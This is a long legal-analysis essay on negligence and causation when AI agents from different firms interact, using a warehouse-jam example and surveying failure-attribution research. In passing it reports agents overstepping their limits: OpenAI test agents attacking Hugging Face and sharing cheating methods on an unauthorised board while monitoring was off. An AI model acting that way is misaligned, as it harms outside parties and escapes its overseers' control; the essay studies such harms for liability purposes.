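A single agent can also be expensive. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent that repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted ledger entry, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. The source is a company blog retelling a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, so the details are second-hand. The agent would have done the same without any other agents. Any dispute would be between the firm that used it and the firms that built it, because there was no second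 deployer to share the blame.

Failure statistics often mix harm caused by agents interacting with harm that one agent could cause alone. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, as summarised by Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, examined more than 1,600 records from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The systems failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. The three most common failures, which made up about 41 percent of the total, were repeating a step, acting against the agent's own reasoning and not recognising when to stop. An agent working alone can make all three mistakes. The study also counts an unfinished or wrong task as a failure whether or not it harmed anyone. It is therefore good evidence that multi-agent systems are unreliable, but a poor guide to how often agents harm people by interacting.

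### Laboratory evidence and real losses

Nearly all the measured rates come from laboratory experiments, which researchers often design to bring out a particular failure. Ma and colleagues ran the shared-cap test only six times per model. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than its test copies did, because they will have different backgrounds and run on models from different companies.

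Most of the experiments also put every agent under one organisation's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes that situation from shared platforms with agreed rules and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. It warns that interactions across company boundaries can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Ma and colleagues could repair their workflows because they were free to rewrite all of them, whereas A and B could each change only their own agent.

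In the largest recent incident outside a laboratory, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the findings of METR, a research institute that reviewed the case. About 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board.

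In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson says that agents used methods others had shared and cited the others' behaviour as a reason to continue. He argues that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. But he notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The incident therefore combined individual misbehaviour with interaction. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, which removed its best chance of noticing the problem in time.

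All of those agents belonged to OpenAI, so Hugging Face would not have to prove which of several companies was responsible. The other real cases also differ from the warehouse example. The Amazon programs belonged to two independent sellers, but no one is known to have lost money. The flash crash involved many firms and heavy losses, but its programs followed much narrower rules than today's agents do. Losses closer to the warehouse example may already be going unrecognised. A firm in C's position would see only that its deliveries had stopped, and might reasonably assume that the warehouse was busy.

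## What counts as negligence when AI agents interact

Suppose firm C has found out that its deliveries stopped because the ordering agents of firms A and B reacted to each other and overloaded the warehouse. To win a negligence claim, C must still show that somebody took too little care. The agents owe no legal duties, so a court has to look at what the people and companies behind them did when they set the agents up and while the backlog was growing.

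### Whose conduct a court judges

The developer of A's agent is mainly responsible for testing it. The developer could run the agent against copies of itself and limit how often it retries a failed order. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This makes sense because, if nobody approves each order, the developer's tests may be the last check on how the agent behaves. A&O Shearman highlights two of the Taskforce's more surprising conclusions, that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" and that sending out software updates could support the argument that it has taken on a duty of care. A developer that updates A's agent every month would then find it harder to argue that its responsibility ended with the sale.

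As the deployer, A decides how much the agent may order and spend and which systems it can reach. A is also best placed to notice when something goes wrong. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises companies to give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task clearly, watch for unexpected activity and be able to stop an agent quickly. These practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers of such agents.

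The user is responsible for the instructions. A purchasing manager who types "keep us in stock whatever it takes" has taken less care than one who adds "but never order more than 300 units an hour". Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the Taskforce's work, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that under English law a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. But users often know only their own instructions, as in Anthropic's experiment with the three translating agents.

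These responsibilities overlap, so each party can blame another. The developer can argue that A should have set a limit, and A can argue that the developer should have supplied one by default. Both may be right, and the judge in the Überlingen case refused to excuse managers on the grounds that someone else could have prevented the disaster.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that American juries decide whether a defendant took enough care by considering how likely an injury was, how bad it could have been and what precautions were available. Suppose that without a limit on A's agent there is a 2 percent chance each year of a jam that costs other firms $900,000. The expected loss is $18,000 a year, so if a limit would cost A only $3,000 a year in delayed orders, A should set one.

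The calculation becomes harder when other firms run agents too. The 2 percent figure is based on their agents having no limits either. If A could count on everyone else to set one, the chance might fall to 0.1 percent and the expected loss to $900, and A's limit would no longer be worth $3,000. If every firm reasoned this way, none would set a limit. Drivers may usually assume that others will drive carefully until they see signs that they aren't. A has no similar reason to assume that B's agent has a limit, because no rule or settled custom requires one. A court should probably expect A to plan for agents without limits.

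### What to compare the conduct with

One possible standard is what a careful human would do in the agent's place. A clerk who got no answer from a busy warehouse would telephone instead of sending the same order 30 times a second. A bookseller would notice that the price of a used book had climbed into the millions. A jury can apply this test without understanding the software. Chatzipanagiotis proposes something similar as a minimum standard for satellites.

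But this test applies to the agent's conduct, and an agent cannot be negligent. Making A liable whenever its agent did worse than a careful clerk would be close to strict liability, because A would have to pay even if it had chosen, tested and monitored the agent properly. Chatzipanagiotis's own reservations about the satellite version apply here too. No human could have traded as fast as the programs in the flash crash, and a court should not excuse an agent that can check every order on record in a second just because a clerk would have missed the same thing.

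A court could instead compare the agent with similar agents. If comparable ordering agents jam a shared queue in 2 out of 100 test runs and A's jams it in 15, A probably chose a bad agent or set it up badly. Real figures like these are starting to appear. In Anthropic's translation experiment, a newer model nearly always reached a truce and two older ones usually did not. A firm that read those results and still used one of the older models for shared work would need a good reason.

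An agent's record is hard to judge because its performance depends on which other agents it meets. In the pricing experiments, whether agents kept prices high depended on how many sellers there were and what methods they used. A's agent could similarly have an excellent record among its own copies and a terrible one alongside B's. An average record may also be a bad one. If every ordering agent on the market floods busy warehouses with requests, being typical doesn't make A's agent safe.

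At present, courts mostly compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable developer, deployer or user would have done. They can still use comparisons with a human clerk or with competing agents as evidence, since an agent that did much worse than either suggests that somebody skipped a test. Whittaker describes how negligence applies to professionals such as doctors and architects, whom English courts compare with competent colleagues. A professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model, for failing to check its output or, as the tools improve, for not using AI at all.

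This is the most workable of the three standards for a dispute between A, B and C, because the court examines decisions that people made, such as leaving off the limit. It works less well when nobody made a bad decision.

### When both agents worked as specified

Suppose A and B each capped its agent at 700 orders an hour, below the warehouse's capacity of 1,000. Each firm tested its agent against copies of the same agent and found no problems. B's developer does not let outsiders test its agent, and A had never heard of B. One morning both agents reach their caps, the warehouse receives 1,400 orders an hour, and C loses $900,000.

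A will argue, correctly, that it could not test against an agent it had no access to, but a careful firm had other options. It could have tested its agent against a crude stand-in, such as a program that orders more whenever deliveries slow down. It could have asked the warehouse how much capacity was usually free. It could also have made its agent order less whenever a backlog appeared, which helps regardless of who else is ordering. Internet software has used a similar approach since the late 1980s, sending data more slowly when networks are congested.

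If both agents had halved their orders when the backlog appeared, 700 orders an hour would have arrived, which the warehouse could have handled. If A's agent alone had done so, 1,050 would have arrived, and the backlog would have grown by 50 orders an hour instead of 400. So one firm's precaution might not have prevented the jam, but it would have given people much more time to react.

A firm could be negligent in monitoring its agent even if both firms set up their agents properly. Suppose the jam lasted three days and cost C $300,000 a day. If a careful deployer would have noticed the backlog and paused its agent by the end of the first day, A's failure to monitor could make it liable for up to $600,000, the last two days' losses. A's inability to test against B's agent would not be a defense, because the claim would rest on what A did after the jam began.

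A firm's inability to test against another firm's agent is therefore a weaker excuse than it first appears. But in some cases, the harm will be over before anyone could react, and both firms will have taken every reasonable precaution. Neither firm would then be negligent, and C would bear the loss.

### Foreseeability depends on the description

A defendant is not negligent for failing to prevent something that a reasonable person would not have foreseen. Whether A could have foreseen the jam depends largely on how one describes the jam.

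A's lawyers would describe the harm narrowly, arguing that nobody could have foreseen that A's agent and a stranger's agent would react to each other in exactly this way. C's lawyers would describe it more broadly, arguing that almost anyone could have foreseen that automated ordering can overload a shared warehouse. A still broader description, that AI agents sometimes cause losses, would make every accident foreseeable and the test useless. C's description seems the best of these because it is specific enough for A to know what to guard against.

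Abungu explains that American courts can consider foreseeability at three points. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty. A jury considers it again when deciding whether the defendant took enough care and whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness (the question of proximate cause).

Most courts describe the harm fairly broadly when they ask whether the defendant took enough care. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they create the same range of dangers.

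Abungu thinks the main obstacle for victims is the question of duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from that question, but most others still consider it, and some, such as New York's, look closely at the particular facts. Abungu imagines a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that no one could have predicted this exact failure, because it came from how the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data. In a state whose courts look closely at the facts, a judge might accept this and dismiss the case before a jury hears what testing the developer did.

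Abungu proposes that courts deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, misalignment (acting against what people intended) or malfunction of the developer's agent. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote. The developer could therefore win, but it would have to explain its testing first.

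Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers choose to make agents unpredictable. They could use simpler models whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer complex ones that perform better. They also choose to let agents make decisions without asking anyone. He argues that a company that made these choices should not escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability that resulted. He answers the objection that the whole industry builds agents this way by arguing that courts have often found an industry's usual practice too careless.

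This argument is good for one agent but weaker when agents interact. The two Amazon booksellers used pricing rules that fit on a single line, so neither had chosen an opaque system. The surprise came from how the rules combined, which neither seller had designed. A's developer can fairly be held to its own design choices, but it did not choose how B's agent works.

Abungu's categories also fit interaction harm awkwardly. Suppose the hospital's agent and a blood bank's delivery agent keep rescheduling around each other until an operation starts too late. Nobody misused either agent, neither malfunctioned, and each did what its owner wanted. Elsewhere Abungu extends the duty to all personal injuries that the developer's agents cause, which would include the patient's. It would not help C, because Abungu excludes purely economic losses.

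Proximate cause may be a bigger problem than he allows. He thinks juries already treat victims fairly on this point, but he also acknowledges that a claim can fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Harm from two agents reacting to each other will often look like that. C's best reply would be that stopped deliveries are an ordinary result of an overloaded warehouse, even if the chain of events was strange.

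Companies may also foresee less harm because they investigate less. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that people in general should not be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, because it often differs from human behaviour in surprising ways. Whether anyone can foresee it depends mostly on how diligently the developer has investigated its own system, and developers currently have little incentive to investigate. The article proposes judging each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew of the system's tendencies. However, when agents from two companies interact, each developer knows only about its own agent, and possibly nobody has studied how the two behave together. A court would have to ask whether a careful developer would have tried to study the interaction.

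### How the 2026 incidents change what companies should expect

Negligence also depends on when the accident happened. Abungu notes that courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, so that hindsight does not make every accident look foreseeable.

Suppose another developer's test agents now attack a hospital, much as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In June 2026, the developer could have argued with some plausibility that such attacks were only a research topic. That argument was no longer plausible by December, because the Hugging Face attack had been widely reported.

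In official guidance in October, NIST, NSA and CISA warned that agents may take uninstructed actions that affect outside parties. They told companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses, and advised them to restrict communication between agents to the intended channels. A developer that ignored this advice could hardly argue in 2027 that an attack by a group of its agents was a surprise.

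The no-fault rule proposed in a forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would avoid the question of foresight by treating the attack as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. Under negligence law, Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI had been careless, and it could start with OpenAI's decision to switch off its monitoring for the tests.

Smaller incidents also count as warnings. An agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, which shows what can happen when an agent is allowed to negotiate with strangers and has no clear spending limit. The three agencies also give unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders as examples of what can go wrong. A deployer that sets no spending limit today has had a warning that the user in the Davos case may not have had.

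A could learn much less about warehouse jams from the attack on Hugging Face, in which one company's agents broke into systems they had no right to enter. Anthropic's laboratory experiment, in which agents flooded a shared system with requests, is much closer to what happened to C. A court would probably expect a company that develops ordering agents to keep up with such research, but it might not expect this of a deployer that sells garden furniture.

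A company's own records can show what it should have expected. The agencies advise companies to define and score near-misses, meaning events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. Lawyers use almost the same words to define negligence. If A had logged two near-misses at the warehouse in the spring and changed nothing, C's lawyers would hardly need an expert witness to show that A should have expected the harm. Some firms might avoid keeping a log for this reason, but they would have to explain why they ignored the agencies' advice.

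### What the UK statement leaves open

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its legal statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court. But Sir Geoffrey Vos, a leading judge, chairs the Taskforce, and Whittaker reports that courts and lawyers have often cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

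The Taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to AI. According to Whittaker, it thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous. It thinks they are likely to be liable for harm the AI causes when acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable.

Nobody misused the ordering agents, but C must still prove both that the jam was foreseeable and that someone fell below the standard of care. If A and B had both capped their agents at 700 orders and taken the other reasonable precautions, C could still lose even after proving that everyone knew warehouses sometimes jam.

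C's loss is also a problem because it is purely economic, and English courts are usually reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from such loss. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, the Taskforce's draft treated the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. That might help C, but the draft also applied the usual principles of negligence, so the courts' reluctance may still apply.

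The statement also does not cover competition claims or how AI systems form contracts, although agents could easily cause disputes over both. It therefore offers little help to customers who overpay because sellers' agents have kept prices high. The contract omission matters when, for example, a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent agree on a room.

The Taskforce uses a list of the participants in a single AI supply chain, from data providers to users and affected third parties, to identify who might be liable. In C's case, A is a user in one chain and an affected third party in another, because B's agent also delayed A's orders. General principles can probably accommodate A's two roles, but the list does not determine how much care A should take to protect itself from B's agent, or to protect others from what the two agents do together.

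### What AB 316 leaves open

AB 316 added the ban on the autonomy defence to California's Civil Code. Air Canada had tried a version of that defence by calling its mistaken chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer 812.02 Canadian dollars. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes the case and reports no example of a defendant winning with this kind of argument. The bill therefore mostly rules out a defence that was already failing.

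TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, feared that courts might read AB 316 as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify what evidence defendants could still present. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). A supporter made the same point and called the bill a small step.

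When agents from two companies, A and B, interact, A cannot blame its own agent for the jam, but it can still argue that B's agent caused it, because A did not develop, modify or use that agent. However, California allows evidence of others' fault only if it concerns a "person or entity". B's agent is neither, so A would have to show that B or the agent's developer had been careless.

If B had capped its agent and monitored it properly, A could not show that. C's claims against both firms might also fail, because each firm could argue, perhaps truthfully, that it took reasonable care. AB 316 does not bar that argument, because denying carelessness is different from blaming the AI.

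### How voluntary standards become evidence

Courts will need a way to decide how much care is reasonable, and published standards are an obvious source. In February 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, launched a programme to support industry-led technical standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that asks companies to limit an agent's powers in advance and to keep people accountable for it.

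All of this is voluntary, so breaking it would not trigger the presumption that American courts apply to ships that break statutory safety rules. It can still influence a jury. Abungu cites Trimarco v. Klein, a 1982 New York case about a tenant who was badly hurt when a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered. Many landlords had by then switched to shatterproof glass. New York's highest court held that a jury could consider this common practice as evidence of what was reasonable, but that it did not settle the matter.

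C's lawyers could use the agencies' guidance in a similar way. If A had no means of pausing its agent at night, they would show the jury the advice to build ways to stop an agent quickly, and A would have to explain why it had none. A could cite the same guidance in its defence if it had followed all the advice. Neither argument would be conclusive, and C could still argue that the advice was too weak.

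A could reasonably object that the agencies wrote their guidance for companies working on the most capable agents, and a program that orders stock may not be one. The guidance is also only a few months old. Landlords had been switching to safer glass for many years before the accident in Trimarco, and a court is unlikely to expect every small firm to follow a government document within weeks.

The guidance also gives little help with the most difficult question, because none of its ten main headings covers testing an agent against another company's agents. If A and B had both followed every practice and the jam had still happened, C would have to argue for a precaution that no published standard had recommended. A court could accept that argument, but C would need persuasive expert witnesses.

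Identity standards may affect whether A is found negligent. If agents routinely identified themselves and their owners, A's agent could detect that it was sharing the warehouse with B's, and A could no longer claim never to have heard of B. A court might then treat A as knowing whatever it could easily have found out, as Mejia-Kaiser expects tribunals to do with satellite operators.

### Can ordinary negligence law cope?

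The Taskforce thinks English law already has the tools it needs. The European think tank interface likewise finds the basic principles in existing tort law. Abungu reports that Herbosch wants targeted refinements to negligence law and sees no need for an overhaul, since a defendant can be liable as long as the general category of harm was foreseeable.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) disagree in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*. They argue that existing law is badly suited to assigning responsibility when nobody could foresee the harmful conduct or the harm, and they suggest using a fund. Abungu also describes Benhamou and Ferland's argument that nobody can predict all the ways an AI system might cause harm. Developers and operators therefore cannot know which precautions would be enough.

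This last argument is weaker than it seems, because many precautions work against failures that nobody predicted, just as a fuse protects a house whichever appliance breaks. A price cap would have limited the Amazon sellers' pricing loop even if neither seller had imagined it. In most of the known interaction failures, somebody left out a simple safeguard of this kind, and a court can ask whether a reasonable firm would have included it.

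Uncertainty about how courts will rule is a more serious problem. Abungu cites Matthew van der Merwe and his colleagues, who think it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable. Judges might disagree about whether the warehouse jam was an ordinary risk of automated ordering or a freak event. Until courts have decided some cases, neither C nor A can predict the result with much confidence.

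Such uncertainty can last for decades. No tribunal has ruled on fault in orbit under the space treaty in more than fifty years. Negligence law should resolve it faster, because C can sue without asking a government to act for it, and national courts can compel parties to hand over documents. Judges could work out fairly quickly what care to expect from the firms that run agents. But Whittaker notes that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, and private settlements set no precedents.

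Even with clear precedent, C would get no compensation if A and B had both been careful. Leaving a loss uncompensated is acceptable between A and B, because each chose to run an agent and expected to profit from it. It is harder to justify for C, which is why some scholars would make the firms that run agents strictly liable to bystanders.

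## Proving which agent caused the harm

Firm C has to prove causation whether it sues firms A and B for negligence or under strict liability. That is hard to do when two agents were placing orders at the same time.

### When the but-for test fails

Suppose A's agent and B's agent each send 600 orders an hour to a warehouse that can process only 1,000, and C's deliveries don't go out as a result. If either agent had not been running, only 600 orders an hour would have arrived and C's deliveries would have gone out, so each agent is a cause under the but-for test.

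Now suppose each agent sends 1,200 orders, enough to jam the warehouse on its own. Removing either agent would not have prevented the jam, so under the but-for test neither caused it, even though there was no other cause. A and B each gain a defence that they did not have when their agents sent half as many orders.

Judges faced this problem long before software existed. The usual example is two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. In a 1920 case about a fire started by a railway engine, Minnesota's Supreme Court let the jury consider whether that fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. That test gives the right answer for the merged fires, but the word "substantial" is little help in less familiar cases.

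A negligence claim can have the same problem at lower volumes. Suppose each agent sends 600 orders, and a careful firm would have capped its agent at 500. If only one firm had set that cap, 1,100 orders would have arrived and the warehouse would still have jammed. Both agents are therefore but-for causes of the jam, but neither firm's carelessness is. On these facts, C would prove causation under strict liability but not in an ordinary negligence claim.

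These sums are also right only if B's agent would have behaved the same way without A's. It might have sent 1,200 orders only because A's orders were delaying its own, and would otherwise have sent 500. In that case A's agent was a but-for cause after all. B's records cover only what its agent did while A's was running, so checking this would require running B's agent again without A's.

### Better tests of causation

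In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright set out the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. Under this test, a defendant's conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of a group of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. When agents A and B each send 1,200 orders to a warehouse with a limit of 1,000, A's orders and the limit are together enough to produce a jam, but the limit alone is not. A's orders are therefore a cause, and B's orders are too, by the same reasoning.

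The test also applies to the missing caps. Two capped agents would have sent 1,000 orders, which the warehouse could barely handle. The 100 extra orders from A's uncapped agent would be enough to jam it. Under this test, A's carelessness and B's carelessness are both causes.

Timing can complicate the but-for question. Suppose A's 1,200 orders arrive at nine o'clock, the warehouse jams and stops accepting orders, and it rejects B's 1,200 orders at ten. B's orders were enough to cause a jam but never entered the queue. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal account of causation that handles such cases. An analyst writes the facts as variables, with equations for how each depends on the others, and asks the but-for question while holding some of the actual facts fixed. If the analyst holds fixed that the warehouse accepted none of B's orders, removing A's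 orders prevents the jam, so A's orders are a cause. B's orders are not a cause whichever facts the analyst holds fixed, because the warehouse had already jammed when they arrived.

When both streams arrive together, Halpern's 2015 version of the account treats the two agents as a joint cause, because only removing both would prevent the jam. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proves that this account and Wright's test agree on all the types of incident it studies. This agreement is useful because a judge is more likely to accept a calculation that follows a test tort lawyers already know.

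Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how much the outcome depended on each agent. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. When A's and B's agents each send 600 orders, the jam already depends on each of them, so k is 0 and each agent's degree is 1. When each sends 1,200, the jam depends on one agent only after someone switches off the other, so k is 1 and each agent's degree is 1/2. With ten agents sending 150 orders each, someone would have to switch off three before the jam depended on each of the remaining seven, so k is 3 and each agent's degree is 1/4.

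These degrees are not shares of the blame, because they can add up to more than 1. They total 2 when two agents send 600 orders each, and 2.5 with the ten agents. They also ignore size, so if A's agent sent 1,200 orders and B's sent 12,000, each would still have a degree of one half. A court could use the measure to decide whether an agent belongs in the case, but could not simply use it to divide C's $900,000.

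### Searching the logs for the mistake

So far C has known what each agent did. In practice, C would start with logs, possibly millions of lines, and would have to find the agent and the step that went wrong. Engineers have the same problem when a team of agents fails at a task, and researchers have been trying to automate the search.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure log, three experts marked the responsible agent and the "decisive error", meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then tried to identify both by reading the log all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving it and picking the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best methods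 found the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. The experts also found the work hard, spending about 84 hours on it and remaining unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones and then to follow errors through the map. On the same logs, this identified the responsible agent 72.3 percent of the time and the responsible step 52.7 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in a similar way but also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress, which is one way two ordering agents can fail. It beat the previous best step scores by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two halves of Who&When.

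Better models explain part of the progress. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply gave logs to Claude Opus 5. In short logs, it identified the agent that caused the failure 66.7 percent of the time and the step where the failure occurred 50.8 percent of the time. In long logs, it identified the agent more often (82.1 percent) but the step less often (35.7 percent). C might therefore learn whose agent caused the harm well before it could show what that agent did wrong, and a negligence claim requires both.

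Long logs are a serious obstacle to finding the step that caused a failure. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested one model on two sets of failures. It found the exact step 46.7 percent of the time on Who&When, but only 23.6 percent of the time on a set whose logs averaged 156 steps, where it also lacked the right answers to the tasks. Some systems could produce much longer logs, since Anthropic's agents made 2.4 million requests in a single run of its queueing experiment.

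Planted mistakes are also much easier to find than natural ones. *Who&When Pro*, a larger test described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the run then failed, so the right answer is certain. In *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a trained program found 88.5 percent of the planted errors in the text logs but only 27.1 percent of the decisive steps in a set of natural failures. Random guessing scored 31 and 9 percent, respectively. On planted errors in types of agent system that were absent from its training, the program scored 49.0 percent, slightly less than always blaming the last step would score. Lawsuits will mostly involve natural failures in unfamiliar systems.

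*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that examines handoffs, checking whether an agent that received information introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it. In one example, a program correctly worked out that Braintree and Honolulu were the American presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Quincy and Honolulu, and later agents repeated the mistake. If a log showed only the wrong final answer, the last agent would appear to be at fault. The method found the right step 57.6 percent of the time on average over five sets of failures. But a suspicious handoff is weak evidence by itself. When the checks flagged a decision as a likely new error, it was the decisive one in 59.5 percent of cases in a set of planted failures, but only 11.9 percent in Who&When.

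In a civil court, C needs to show only that its account is more likely than not. A tool that names the right agent 72 percent of the time does not necessarily meet that standard, because the figure is an average over tasks with one known culprit and a complete log. It gives little idea of how likely the tool is to be right about this warehouse. American federal judges also consider a method's error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. The tool is better used to help C's expert find the relevant parts of the log, so that the expert can prove the point from the log itself.

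Even a perfect score on Who&When would not show that a method can find every agent at fault, because the test allows only one culprit. When several mistakes were decisive, Zhang and colleagues count only the earliest. A court following that rule would blame only whichever of A and B went wrong first.

### Grading several causes at once

Du and Chen built Audita to handle shared causes. Every agent signs each message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages so that anyone can detect later changes. After a harm, the program first discards commands with no causal path to it, like B's bounced orders. It then gives each remaining agent a degree of responsibility and checks the result by rerunning the events without the suspected cause. It reports causation separately from breach, so it can show that an agent broke a rule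 without contributing to the harm, or the reverse.

Audita did well in Du and Chen's own tests. In one, a team of agents solved school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen measured how far each method's responsibility scores were from the true ones, with zero as a perfect result. Audita scored 0.159 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.589 for a language model reading the log. In 138 of the 145 failures, the solver that made the mistake shared responsibility with the aggregator, whose duty, if carried out, would have stopped the mistake from mattering.

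Another test of Audita used simulated factory accidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. Its error was zero on every type of accident. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while language models named a culprit every time, even when the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

The true answers came from the same theory of responsibility that the program uses, so the perfect score is evidence that the program applies the theory correctly, but not that a court should accept the theory. The program was also compared with open models from 2024, and today's best models might narrow the gap.

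Audita's advantage depends on rerunning the events. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a stripped-down version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8 percent of the time and the responsible step 32.1 percent of the time, about the same as a language model. An exact rerun requires the same model, settings and environment. If A's agent uses a commercial model that its developer has since updated, C's expert can at best run the new version many times and report how often the jam disappears.

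The computing time also doubles with each additional candidate cause and passes one second at about eight candidates. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 40 would take more than a century. This is manageable for two ordering agents, but in a market with dozens, someone would first have to narrow the list. Audita also requires the harm to occur at an identifiable moment, as a jam does, so it does not cover cases where customers slowly overpay because sellers' agents keep prices high.

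When Du and Chen changed the agents' duties but not the events, the causes stayed the same, while the findings of fault changed in 69.8 percent of incidents. This may be their most useful result for lawyers. With better tracing, C could learn what A's agent did, but whether A should have capped it would still be open to argument.

A graph of agents also has to link the agents to people. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy protected material on a large scale, though the user never asked for that. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine an agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and guarded against. This could help show which human choice made a harmful step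 likely. But the developer designs much of an agent, so a court would have to be careful not to hold those features against a deployer that could not see or change them.

### The records a court would need

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. A court would need somewhat more than these records for the warehouse jam.

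| Record | What it would help to prove | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each agent and of the firm running it | Whom C can sue | The firm, and the warehouse if agents must log in |
| Each order, with the times of sending and arrival | What entered the queue, and in what sequence | The firm and the warehouse |
| The earlier messages or delays that an agent was reacting to | Whether A's agent set off B's | The firm |
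| The agent's instructions, limits and permissions | Whether the firm took enough care | The firm |
| Model version, settings and the results of any tools it used | What the agent would have done in other circumstances | The firm and the developer |

C holds none of these records, only its own record of deliveries that did not arrive. A may have perfect records of its own agent and none of B's. The warehouse's order log would be the best place to start, since it covers both agents and the warehouse has less reason than A or B to misrepresent the facts, though it might want to hide its own failure to limit orders.

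Causation is harder to prove when agents delegate tasks to other agents. Srinivasan points out that a deployer may not even know which other agents its own agent called on. Engineers are developing common formats for logging what agents do, including one from the OpenTelemetry project, and protocols from Anthropic and Google already set out how agents from different companies communicate. But no law requires companies to use these formats or protocols when one agent hands a task to another. Identifying the agent matters most, because otherwise C has nobody to sue, however detailed the log is.

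The order of events can be hard to establish. If operator A's clock runs two seconds fast and its agent sends 30 requests a second, the 60 requests it sent just before an action by B's agent will appear to come after it. That could reverse the finding about which agent reacted to the other. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, warns that such sequences become more contentious when they combine several sources. Delivery receipts from the warehouse help because they record both agents' requests using the same clock.

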